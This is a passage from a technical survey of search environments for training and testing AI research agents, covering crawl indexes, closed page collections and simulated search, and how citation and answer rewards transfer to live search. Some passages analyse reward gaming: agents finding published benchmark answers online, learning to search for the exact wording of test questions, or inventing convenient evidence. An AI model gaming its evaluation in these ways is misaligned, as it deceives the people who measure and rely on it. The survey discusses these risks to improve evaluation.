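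R1-Searcher also switched successfully from its local search engine to Google. With Google, it answered 18.2% more of the Bamboogle questions correctly, raising its accuracy from 52.8% to about 62%. In that test, however, GPT-4o-mini summarized each web page before the agent saw it. The summaries probably helped an agent used to 100-word passages, but an agent that cited pages from them could copy their errors, the same risk as with InfoAgent's page summaries.

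## DeepResearchGym: a web crawl served as a search engine

A crawl snapshot, unlike a Wikipedia dump, usually has several pages on a topic, from sites of varying quality. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers free access to a search engine over two such snapshots. It was designed to compare research agents under equal conditions, and later work has used it for training.

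### Two crawls and one search engine

The first snapshot is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million pages. ClueWeb22 contains about 10 billion web pages from 2022, and its category B consists of roughly 200 million of the most visited ones, including Wikipedia and the major news sites. The compilers sampled these pages using a commercial search engine's importance scores and filtered out spam. The second snapshot is the week 51 crawl of 2024 from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages made for training language models. It has over 180 million documents and is more recent than ClueWeb22 but noisier.

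An embedding model, MiniCPM-Embedding-Light, turns each page into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. The model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, or several thousand words, so a typical page can stay whole instead of being split into 100-word blocks, as Wikipedia is in Search-R1. When an agent sends a query, the model converts it the same way, and the engine returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

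Comparing every query with 87 million pages would be slow, so the engine uses DiskANN, an approximate nearest-neighbour search method. DiskANN links each page to similar ones in advance. During a search, it follows these links towards pages closer to the query and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. The engine divides each crawl into parts of up to 25 million documents, searches the parts in parallel and merges the results.

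The engine misses fewer pages when it considers a longer list of candidates. With 500 candidates, it found 95.4% of the pages that an exact search would have placed in the top ten, compared with 90.0% with 100 candidates. The longer list hardly made the results more useful. On a set of real search questions, it raised the share of clicked pages that appeared in the first 100 results from 78.1% to 78.4%. By default, the engine considers five times as many candidates as the number of results requested. When an agent asks for ten results, the engine considers only 50 candidates, so in ordinary use it probably misses more than 10% of the true top ten.

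It misses the same ones every time, though. The pages, embedding model and index stay the same, so a query returns the same ranking in every run. By contrast, DR Tulu's developers found that only about three of ten Google results kept the same rank after a week.

Anyone can use the FineWeb index immediately, but ClueWeb22 requires a signed licence that restricts it to research, which could rule it out for a company training a commercial product. According to the Lemur Project's *The ClueWeb22 Dataset*, licence holders can access it through DeepResearchGym or download category B's text (511 gigabytes), both at no charge. Ning and colleagues have also released the code for running the whole search engine locally, so a training run doesn't have to depend on their server.

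### The saved page behind each address

DeepResearchGym has a fetch endpoint that takes a URL and returns the text the crawler saved from that page, so a judge can score citations without the live web. It typically responds in 0.09 seconds.

Suppose an agent uses the ClueWeb22 index to research the tram network from the earlier example, and the crawl includes the operator's page. The search returns the page as it was in 2022, with a figure of 29 million passengers for 2021. The agent writes that the trams carried 29 million passengers in 2021 and cites the page's address. A language model then extracts the report's claims and their cited addresses. The scoring program sends the operator's address to the fetch endpoint, receives the 2022 page and passes it to the judge. The judge finds that the page fully supports the claim and scores the citation 1. The judge would read the same text in a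 rerun years later.

A reader who opens the address in December 2026 may find only newer figures, or no page at all. Roughly a third of ordinary pages of that age are probably gone. Only licence holders can access the saved copy. Developers could print the crawl date beside each citation and link to a Wayback Machine copy where one exists.

If the report says, without giving a date, that the trams carry 29 million passengers a year, the judge will probably accept the claim because the saved page supports it, even though the number is several years out of date. A reward based on an old crawl gives the agent no incentive to date its figures, because the pages used to check them never change.

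The fetch endpoint makes invented addresses easier to recognize, because the crawl has no text for them and a failed request is less ambiguous than on the live web. A request for a real page outside the crawl would also fail, but the agent could not have read that page during the rollout.

The judge's evidence matches what the agent read slightly less closely than in DR Tulu, where the judge saw the exact snippets. The fetch endpoint returns the whole saved page. If an agent's software showed the agent only the beginning, and the agent guessed a figure that appears further down, the citation would still count as supported.

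### The same agents with commercial search and with the crawl

Ning and colleagues ran existing agents twice, first with the commercial search service that each normally uses and then with ClueWeb22-B. The questions came from Researchy Questions, a set of about 96,000 queries from Bing's logs that had led people to read several pages. They chose the 1,000 test questions for which people had clicked the most pages, and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the agents' reports.

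Their two citation measures are simpler than DR Tulu's:

citation recall = claims with at least one citation / all claims

citation precision = average support score of the cited claims

The support score is 1, 0.5 or 0, as in DR Tulu. Recall counts only whether a citation is present, so a citation to an irrelevant page raises it as much as a good one. Ning and colleagues tested Perplexity's research agent only with its own search, and it had a recall of 99.2% but a precision of 55.7%. They found that commercial agents often cite a source for a whole section instead of for a specific claim, and sometimes cite pages that a program can't fully read.

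Of the agents tested on both engines, only GPT-Researcher and OpenDeepSearch cited sources regularly. GPT-Researcher coordinates several model calls that plan, search and draft, while OpenDeepSearch alternates between searching and reasoning. The table also shows coverage, the share of key points in the clicked pages that also appear in the report.

| Agent | Search | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
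|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Commercial | 89.1 | 94.3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-Researcher | ClueWeb22-B | 85.4 | 90.8 | 64.7 |
| OpenDeepSearch | Commercial | 85.9 | 97.8 | 32.9 |
| OpenDeepSearch | ClueWeb22-B | 81.3 | 94.8 | 42.8 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that the crawl preserves the agents' performance. Citation precision and recall each fall by only 3 to 5 points, but their product falls from about 84% to about 77% for both agents. This product is approximately the average support for all claims, with uncited claims counted as 0.

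The commercial results may understate how well the agents cited. The judge scores those reports against cited pages fetched from the live web, and some pages will have blocked the program or failed to load. The crawl has no such failures, yet citations scored lower there, probably because it had fewer suitable pages. The search engine's ranking could also have contributed.

The questions also favour the crawl. The clicks recorded in Researchy Questions lead to pages in ClueWeb22, so the crawl contains pages that people found useful for these questions. The expected loss is therefore a few points when the crawl covers the topic well, but it could be much larger for questions about recent events or obscure subjects.

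The same bias may explain why coverage rose. One question is why used car prices have increased. GPT-Researcher's report, which Ning and colleagues print in full, cites articles from April 2025, so it must have come from live search. It attributes the increase mainly to the 2025 tariffs and secondly to the pandemic's supply shortages. But the key points for this question come from pages saved by 2022, before those tariffs. An agent that searches the 2022 crawl is more likely to cover those points, even if its report is less useful to someone asking in 2025.

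Ning and colleagues tested their automatic scores against human judgment, but the test tells us little about the citation scores. Seven of the paper's authors compared pairs of reports on 210 questions without knowing which agent had written them. Their choices agreed well with the citation scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for both precision and recall (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). But the annotators chose the better report overall, based on how informative, coherent and accurate it was, and did not check whether each source supported its claim. Some agents hardly cited at all and also wrote weaker reports, which could produce high agreement even if the automatic judge often misread individual sources.

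### Stable averages and scattered questions

Ning and colleagues also compared the two engines question by question, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. The stronger agents' coverage scores showed moderate to high correlations, so questions that went well with one engine tended to go well with the other. Clarity and insight scores correlated less, and citation scores least. How well GPT-Researcher cites on a particular question with the crawl is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will cite on the same question with live search.

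Ning and colleagues explain that giving an agent different documents changes the claims in its report as well as the support for them. The agent with live search wrote about tariffs, but with the 2022 crawl it would have to write about something else. The two citation scores for that question would then apply to different sets of claims.

But some of the scatter probably has nothing to do with the search engine. An agent writes a different report each time, and the judge is not fully consistent either. If a and b are the correlations between repeated runs on the crawl and on live search, a standard formula for measurement error gives approximately

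observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

If repeated runs on the same engine correlated at only 0.5, two equivalent engines would also correlate at 0.5. High average scores make this worse, because when most reports score close to the maximum, the real differences between questions are small and noise can easily change their order. Ning and colleagues report no repeated runs with the same engine, so it isn't clear how much of the scatter comes from changing engines.

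An agent's average score on the frozen crawl can still predict its average score on the live web. If the two scores for one question typically differ by 20 points in either direction, these random differences would shift the average over 1,000 independent questions by only about 0.6 points. A consistent difference would not shrink this way. GPT-Researcher's precision was 3.8 points lower on the crawl and OpenDeepSearch's was 4.5 points lower, so adding about 4 points to a frozen score might give a fair estimate of the live one. Two agents are too few to rely on this, though, and neither had trained on the crawl. A policy trained to maximize its score on the crawl could score higher there than on the live web.

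GRPO compares only reports on the same question, so a low correlation between crawl and live-web scores across questions is not necessarily a problem. Suppose four reports score 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 on the crawl. If the same four ways of searching and writing scored 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 on the live web, the question's average would differ by 0.3, but the advantages would be identical. If they instead scored 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the averages would match, but every advantage would have the wrong sign. The comparison by Ning and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because doing so would require several reports on each question from both engines.

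If such reversals are random, they mainly slow learning. With the order reversed on three questions in ten, the average update would still point in the right direction, at 40% of its full strength. Consistent differences between the engines are more harmful. DeepResearchGym matches queries by meaning, so putting an exact phrase in quotation marks or restricting a search to one site probably has little effect. A policy trained there is therefore unlikely to learn these techniques, although they can be valuable on Google. Learning to report sources accurately, however, should be useful with any engine.

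### Agents trained on the crawl and tested on live search

Some of DeepResearchGym's developers have trained agents entirely on ClueWeb22 and tested them on Google results through Serper. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The agents could search but not open pages, and the search tool returned cleaned passages. They received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of citations.

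The paper is mainly about wasted rollouts, those in groups that teach the policy nothing because every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. For a question that the policy answers correctly with probability p, the chance of this in a group of K rollouts is

p^K + (1 − p)^K

With four rollouts and p = 0.9, the chance is 66%. Some methods discard such questions. Coelho and colleagues put them back in the pool, since a question that is too hard early in training may be solvable later. They remove a question once it has contributed to an update. By the end of training, about three quarters of the useful groups came from questions that had previously yielded none.

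Language models wrote the training questions from pages in the crawl, which ensured that the crawl could support the answers. Some questions required following links from page to page, and others required comparing several people or things. The models being trained first learned from 6,300 successful demonstrations by GPT-4.1-mini, also recorded on the crawl, and then trained on 10,000 other questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on seven question-answering sets, all with live search.

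| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 59.8 |
| Demonstrations only | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| Plus standard GRPO | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| Plus GRPO with extra questions per step, no recycling | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| Plus GRPO with extra questions per step and recycling | 66.0 | 71.3 |

Reinforcement learning with recycling added 10.8 points to the smaller model and 7.2 to the larger one, although neither had used live search in training. Much of what they learned on a 2022 crawl therefore worked on Google in 2026, at least for short answers. The benefit of recycling itself is less certain because the last three rows differ only slightly. The reported standard errors of about 0.2 points come from repeated tests of a trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

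The crawl made these comparisons much cheaper. Each run used about 84,500 rollouts. At ten searches per rollout and Brave's price of $5 per 1,000 searches, the searches for one run would have cost about $4,200, and those for the six runs in the table about $25,000.

The 1.7B model's 66.0 is also close to the 66.3 of ASearcher and above the 61.8 of DeepResearcher, both 7B agents trained on the live web. This counts against Wan and colleagues' conclusion that agents trained on static data consistently do worse. But both this comparison and theirs involve different base models and training methods, so neither isolates the effect of the search environment.

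Coelho and colleagues did not train a matching agent on live search, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by training on the crawl instead. The revised version of *DeepResearchGym* adds a case study on agents that give short answers, and reports that models trained in the sandbox can generalize to commercial search. That fits the controlled experiments with Wikipedia and with stored responses, which found losses of only about two points. None of these experiments rewarded citations.

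With a citation reward, questions that the policy already answers correctly every time could still help it learn to cite. Late in training, the 1.7B model answered about 35% of the sampled questions correctly on all four attempts, and the 4B model nearly 50%. A reward for correct answers alone gives those four attempts the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. But the answers can differ in how well their sources support them, and a reward like the one in *Chaining the Evidence*, which adds credit for evidence only when the answer is correct, would then score them differently. The policy would still learn nothing from questions it got wrong on all four attempts.

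### What a crawl from 2022 leaves out

ClueWeb22 contains nothing about events after 2022, and even the FineWeb crawl is two years old. Coelho and colleagues wrote their questions from the crawl to avoid unanswerable ones, but this also gave their agents little practice at recognizing when evidence is missing.

The model's training data may also include more recent facts than the crawl. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its training data could name a city's new mayor while every page in ClueWeb22 names the old one. The judge would then find no support for an answer that names the new mayor, but give full marks to one that names the old mayor and cites a page. This reward trains the agent to rely on its sources over what it learned earlier, which generally helps citation accuracy but makes it less likely to question an outdated page. Telling both the agent and the judge the date of the crawl, and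 asking for answers as of that date, would reduce the conflict.

Both indexes contain only English pages. Coelho and colleagues suspect that this hurt their agents on WebWalkerQA, a website navigation test that includes other languages. The 4B model scored 36.3% there, slightly below an earlier 1.7B agent's 37.2%, although it beat that agent on the two other difficult benchmarks they tested.

ClueWeb22-B's focus on popular sites is partly an advantage, since commercial search engines also tend to favour well-known pages. But the crawl may lack less popular sources, such as a small tram operator's statistics. The spam filter also removes many of the poor sources that an agent on the live web must learn to reject, and bot checks never block pages from the fetch endpoint. An agent trained only on this crawl would first encounter these obstacles after training.

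As an inexpensive first test of transfer, a team could train an agent on ClueWeb22 and measure its citations on FineWeb, where the pages are newer and less carefully selected. For addresses that appear in both crawls, the judge could also check the same claim against the 2022 and 2024 text. This would show how often a page stops supporting a claim, without any requests to the live web. Both indexes use the same search engine, however, so the transfer test would not reveal whether the agent has learned habits that work only with that engine.

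## RetroSearch, BrowseComp-Plus and OpenResearcher: pages collected for a known set of questions

A general crawl such as ClueWeb22 may lack the pages that answer a particular question. Developers can avoid this by fixing a list of questions first, then searching the live web for pages that answer them. They add other pages as distractors and close the collection, so an agent can find only the pages in it. For the invented tram question, the collection would contain the operator's statistics page, other pages about trams and passenger numbers, and everything gathered for the other questions.

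### RetroSearch: a live ranking of stored pages

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 89 research tasks of eight types, such as finding a number, tracing a claim to its original source or compiling a dataset. (DR Tulu's DeepResearchBench is a different benchmark.) For each task, a program searched for background, used the results to write more specific queries, expanded those in turn and saved the pages it found. The team avoided using an agent for this because the collection might then have favoured agents that search in a similar way.

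Their search system, RetroSearch, handles a query in five steps:

1. It sends the query to Google through Serper.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result, first among the saved pages and then in other archives such as Common Crawl.
3. It removes every result that has no stored copy.
4. A language model writes new snippets from the beginning of each remaining page.
5. It returns the list in Serper's usual format.

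A page outside the store therefore disappears from the search results without an error message. Bosse and colleagues don't describe what happens if an agent opens such a page from an address it remembers. Common Crawl fills few of the gaps for current events, because most news sites block its crawler.

RetroSearch freezes the page text but not the ranking. Every query still needs a paid live search, and the same query can return a different list in a later run. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that when agents "forecast" events that have already happened, Google may rank a page higher because of what happened later, which gives the agent a hint. The paper's archive avoids this by ranking old news pages and Wikipedia revisions locally, with BM25 and word statistics from before the forecast date.

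Bosse and colleagues ran agents based on 11 models both on the live web and with RetroSearch. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.39 on the live web and 0.35 with RetroSearch. Nine of the 11 agents did worse with RetroSearch, and the largest drop was from 0.48 to 0.39, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.92). Each agent attempted each task only twice, so the differences for single models are uncertain, but missing pages probably lowered the scores by a few hundredths.

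Bosse and colleagues charted the score distribution for each task type but published no averages by type. A test of models without tools suggests that the effect of missing pages varies between types. When judging how likely a claim is to be true, models without tools averaged 0.61 and agents on the live web averaged 0.62, so missing pages could hardly affect the score. Deriving a number or gathering evidence was practically impossible without tools. The overall average may therefore understate the loss from missing pages on tasks that depend on search.

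### BrowseComp-Plus: separating the search engine from the model

Chen, Ma and colleagues built *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025, revised 2026) from the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that support every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 provided no evidence and 137 for which a program could not retrieve one of the pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours marking the passages that justify each clue and searching for replacements where the evidence was insufficient. After this, 830 questions remained.

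The team collected distractors by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and saving up to 100 Google results for each query. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and 76 distractors.

Since the documents never change, researchers can change either the search engine or the model and keep the other fixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without search, with BM25, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. The models are from 2025 and are no longer the strongest, but the method works for any model.

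| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Search-R1, 32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 |

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 35 points when both used the better engine, so that difference must come from the models. Switching to the better engine added 14 points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, 58 points more than it did by searching with the better engine. Its errors with search were therefore mostly failures to find the evidence, since failures to reason from the evidence accounted for only 6.5 points. This calculation is impossible on the live web, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant pages.

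"Finding" still depends on both the engine and the model, since a stronger model writes better queries and searches more often. GPT-5 made over 20 searches per question, while Search-R1, which had trained on much easier questions with at most four actions, made fewer than two. Search-R1 had switched successfully from Wikipedia to Google on short questions, but that success evidently did not extend to long searches.

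### Counting cited evidence

Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to cite documents in their explanations. They measured

citation recall = evidence documents cited / all evidence documents for the question

This differs from citation recall in DR Tulu and DeepResearchGym, which both count claims. With the better engine, GPT-5 retrieved 79.0% of the evidence documents and cited 61.1%, so it did not cite nearly a quarter of the evidence it had found. gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4 and retrieved slightly more evidence, but its citation recall was lower, at 29.3% compared with 36.7%.

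A program can compute this score by comparing document numbers, without a judge. As a training reward, it would avoid noise from both the judge and the web. But it doesn't check whether a document supports the sentence that cites it, and it doesn't penalize citing every retrieved document. Training would also need a precision check, which would probably require a judge.

### OpenResearcher: long searches in a larger collection

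In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of pages for producing training data, whereas BrowseComp-Plus is a test. They took about 6,000 questions from a public dataset and used Serper to search Google for each question together with its answer. This gave them 10,000 pages likely to contain the evidence, which they mixed with 15 million pages from FineWeb as distractors.

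The agent has three tools. `search` returns titles, addresses and snippets, `open` shows a page's full text, and `find` locates an exact string on the open page. In a test on BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-120B answered 43.9% of the questions correctly with `search` alone, 56.4% with `open` added and 62.2% with all three. The agent was right more often when it opened a page with the answer (87%) than when such a page appeared among its results (62%).

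To generate the training data, gpt-oss-120B attempted each question 16 times without seeing the answer. This produced over 97,000 usable trajectories, or records of complete attempts, averaging 53 tool calls, with a maximum of 185. Li and colleagues estimate that the 5.76 million searches would have cost $5,760 through Serper. Their local search engine had no per-search fee but needed its own graphics processors.

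They then trained a 30B model from NVIDIA to imitate the roughly 55,000 trajectories with correct answers. This training used no reinforcement learning or live search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Search in the test | Original model | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Closed collection | 20.8 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| BrowseComp | Live | 10.6 | 26.3 | 15.7 |
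| GAIA | Live | 50.5 | 64.1 | 13.6 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Live | 55.0 | 65.0 | 10.0 |

Training clearly helped the model on the live web, although the gains there were less than half as large. The test included only about 100 questions each for GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, so the gains on those two benchmarks are rough estimates.

When Li and colleagues repeated the process without the 10,000 evidence pages, the teacher's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 43.8%, and the trained model scored 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, worse than the original model. The teacher must have taken many of its remaining correct answers from memory or from other pages. A student that imitates answers from memory gets little practice at finding evidence, so a correct answer alone is a poor sign that a trajectory is worth copying.

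In another experiment that supports this, models trained only on correct trajectories, only on incorrect ones, or on both scored within 0.6 points of each other. The students apparently learned how to search even from trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. The prompts asked for citations, and one asked for the exact lines of the page, which would make checking easy. But Li and colleagues neither measured citation quality nor filtered the trajectories by it, so the students may also have copied the teacher's citation errors.

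### Collections from guessed queries and stored trajectories

Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *MM-DeepResearch* to train agents that work with text and images. They had a GPT model generate several search queries for each question, then downloaded the resulting pages before training. They added a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for breadth. One of the agents' tools queries another language model for specialist knowledge instead of searching this collection, so some of what the agents read has no source page to cite.

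The reward covered only correct answers and format. Live search would have cost about $640 per hundred training steps and taken about 60 seconds per sample, compared with one second locally. In tests, the trained 8B agent scored 65.9% on SimpleVQA and 67.8% on MMSearch with live search, and 63.4% and 62.7% with the local collection. The differences amount to about eight of the 300 SimpleVQA questions and nine of the 171 MMSearch questions.

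Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, removed the search engine from training altogether. Their 8B model first imitated 33,000 stored trajectories. It then trained on 21,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse trajectory for the same question, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a better trajectory T⁺ and a worse one T⁻, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(T⁺) − Δ(T⁻)])

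Δ(T) is the change in the log-probability of trajectory T since the start of DPO, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the better trajectory becomes more probable relative to the worse one. No tools run during this training, so the results and pages can't change.

The trajectories came from the live web, though. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 11.2 tool calls for their questions, and at that rate 33,000 trajectories contain about 370,000 calls. If all of these were searches at $1 per thousand, they would have cost $370, not counting discarded attempts and those for the preference pairs. The team spent about as much, $350, on live search in a short trial of 50 GRPO steps. The saving comes from being able to train any number of models on the same trajectories.

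DPO raised the model's scores on all six live benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Compared with WebExplorer-8B, which trained with reinforcement learning on live search, OffSeeker scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on the other three, including both versions of BrowseComp, which require the longest searches. The two models also differ in their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live training.

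Stored pairs could also teach citation. A judge could check every citation once against the stored page text, and the developers could then pair well-supported reports with poorly supported ones. But the model could not try new queries and see the results, as it could with even a small closed collection.

### How much easier than the web?

Answers are easier to find in a collection built around them. In BrowseComp-Plus, roughly one document in 20 is evidence for some question. Li and colleagues' model answered 54.8% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with the closed collection, but only 26.3% of the original BrowseComp questions on the live web. The 436 questions that Chen and colleagues left out may be harder, which could explain part of the gap. If the live test used all 1,266 questions, the model answered 333 correctly. Even if all of those were among the 830, its live score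 on the 830 would be 40%, almost 15 points lower than with the closed collection.

Some of this advantage comes from factors other than the number of pages. The model had trained with the same kind of search engine it used in the closed test. Chen and colleagues had also removed questions whose evidence a program couldn't download, so the agent never ran into paywalls or bot checks.

A closed collection is not always easier than the live web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, which is higher than its BrowseComp-Plus result with BM25 but lower than its result there with the better engine. RetroSearch was slightly harder than the live web because it keeps Google's ranking and only removes pages. MM-DeepResearch's collection was also harder, probably because the team gathered its pages for the training questions, not the test.

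The usual remedy is to add distractors, but their kind matters as much as their number. OpenResearcher has 1,500 distractors for every evidence page, but a random page about cooking is unlikely to mislead an agent looking for a tram operator's statistics. BrowseComp-Plus has 76 distractors per question, which are more likely to mislead an agent because they came from searches on the same topic.

Bosse and colleagues identify a bias that is harder to fix. Developers can easily predict the path to the right answer and include those pages, but they can't predict the many paths to wrong answers. If the collection lacks the outdated blog post that gives the wrong passenger figure, the agent never has to reject it and, like an agent trained on Wikipedia, gets little practice at choosing between sources.

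OpenResearcher, MM-DeepResearch and OffSeeker all did well in live tests, which is the most convincing evidence that skills learned from prepared material transfer to some extent. But all three teams scored only answers and didn't check whether the citations were accurate, on the live web or anywhere else.

### Good pages that earn no credit

Suppose an agent states the correct number of tram passengers and cites the city's annual report, which contains it. If the report is not in the collection, the judge cannot check the citation. A score of zero is defensible during training, when the agent could not have opened the report, but unfair when evaluating agents that search the live web. Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial research products to RetroSearch, so those products had access to pages that RetroSearch lacks.

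Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some documents inside the collection may contain relevant information but not be labelled as evidence. Citation recall gives no credit for citing these documents, even when they fully support the claim. In GRPO, a report that cites one would get a lower advantage than an equally good report that cites a labelled document. A judge that reads the cited text would avoid this error, so labels work better for measuring what an agent missed than for deciding whether a citation is good.

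### Benchmark answers on the web

A closed collection can prevent an agent from looking up a benchmark's published questions and answers, which a live search may find. Chen and colleagues cite *Search-time data contamination* (2025), by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, which documents that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. An agent could gain up to three points by finding them, without doing any research.

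A citation reward would not detect this problem, because a page that contains both the question and its answer fully supports the answer, and the judge would give the citation full marks. If the training questions are also online, the policy may even learn to search for their exact wording.

Blocking known pages helps only partly. About a quarter of the tasks in *Deep Research Bench* work only if the agent can't open certain pages that contain the answer. Bosse and colleagues could block these pages for their own agents but not for commercial products, so they tested those products on the other 66 tasks. For questions about past events, blocking particular pages isn't enough because the answers could be anywhere on the live web. FutureSearch, the company behind RetroSearch, has agents forecast the outcomes of 2,386 questions that are already settled. The agents search a frozen snapshot so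 that they can't look up the answers, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page.

A model searching a closed collection can still answer from memory. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp, because the models answered about 20% and 26% of its questions, respectively, without searching. Answers can also leak into the collection while developers gather pages. OpenResearcher's search queries combined each question with its answer, which made them especially likely to find pages containing both. Before closing a collection, developers should search it for the wording of their own questions and remove any page that contains it.

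## ZeroSearch, SearchGym and other simulated search environments

A closed collection still consists of pages that people wrote and published, but in simulated search a language model writes the results, either when the query arrives or in advance as a collection for a local search engine. Some developers use the term more loosely. *REDSearcher* (2026) calls its environment simulated, although it holds Wikipedia text and stored results from real searches, and the "virtual world" of *LiteResearcher* holds copies of real web pages. Unlike those pages, a document invented by a language model has no source, which matters little for a reward based on the final answer but a great deal for one based on citations.

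### ZeroSearch: a language model in place of Google

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced Google during training with a simulator, a language model fine-tuned to write search results. They first had a model answer questions with a real search engine and saved its queries and results. The model labelled each result "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. The simulator learned to write both kinds from these examples. Its prompt contains the query from the model being trained, the word "useful" or "noisy", the original question and the correct answer. The simulator then writes five documents of about 30 words each.

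Because the simulator's prompt includes the answer, even a small model can write useful results on subjects its training data barely covered. But a vague query can also return the answer, which weakens the policy's incentive to word its queries well.

The share of noisy results rises during training. At step i of m, the probability that a search returns noisy documents is

p(i) = p_start + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (p_end − p_start)

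For policies with 7 billion parameters, p rises from 0 to 0.75. It reaches about 0.10 after a quarter of the training, 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.46 after three quarters, so most of the increase comes in the second half. This schedule is meant to let the policy learn the format of the task before it learns to cope with poor results.

Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant noise level of 50%. The rising schedule scored 1.9 points higher for a Qwen model and 1.2 points higher for a Llama model. But under the rising schedule, noise never exceeded 25% for the Qwen model and reached 50% only at the end for the Llama model. The constant condition had much more noise overall, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from increasing the noise gradually and how much came from having less of it.

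The table shows a 3B policy's average percentage of exact matches on seven question sets after training with simulators of different sizes. Every test used Google.

| Size of simulator | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| 7B | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| 14B | 31.5 | 34.5 |

The same policy scored 32.8% after training with Google and 8.8% without any training. The fine-tuned 7B simulator matched Google, and the 14B simulator beat it by 1.7 points. That lead is small, given that changing the training algorithm lowered the score with the 14B simulator by up to 1.8 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the lead to their control over document quality, which Google doesn't offer.

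When Sun and colleagues tested the 7B agent with Google, it answered 66.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. A ZeroSearch agent reached only 31.4% in Wan and colleagues' test. The difference makes it more likely that Wan and colleagues' test put the agent at a disadvantage.

Whether a simulator saves money depends on the search service it replaces. Sun and colleagues estimate that a run with 64,000 searches would cost $587 through SerpAPI, compared with $71 for the GPUs that run the 14B simulator. But at Serper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches, the same run would cost $64, slightly less than the simulator.

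### SSRL: a policy that answers its own searches

In *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy acts as its own search simulator. It writes a query, writes the search results from memory and continues its reasoning, all in one text. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

After training, Fan and colleagues replaced some or all of the self-written results with real ones from Google or a local collection. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches on six question sets.

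| Model | No real results | Up to one real search | Up to three | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four models improved, and Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 18 points. The larger Llama model got worse. With up to three real searches, its score on Natural Questions fell from 48.0% to 33.2%. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differ too much from the text the model had learned to write for itself.

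Replacing invented search results with real ones also lowered scores on BrowseComp, from 6.2% to 4.1% for Llama and from 3.9% to 1.4% for Qwen. For this test, Fan and colleagues trained the two 3B models on the test questions themselves, using each model's most frequent answer as the label because the correct answers were hidden. With scores this low, the drop is weak evidence about transfer in general, but it shows that real evidence doesn't automatically help a policy that learned to work from memory.

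SSRL is a poor fit for a citation reward because the policy writes its own evidence, a behavior that R1-Searcher's format rules had to forbid. Fan and colleagues exclude the self-written results from the update, which would weaken the incentive to invent supporting evidence. But the policy could still learn to write queries that lead it to produce convenient results.

Fan and colleagues also raise a doubt about ZeroSearch's comparison with Google. The baseline in that comparison is Search-R1, which Sun and colleagues say they trained with a real search engine. Fan and colleagues list the same scores for a Llama version of the baseline but give Wikipedia as its training source. If they are right, ZeroSearch may have matched training with a Wikipedia dump rather than with live search.

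### SearchGym: an invented encyclopedia

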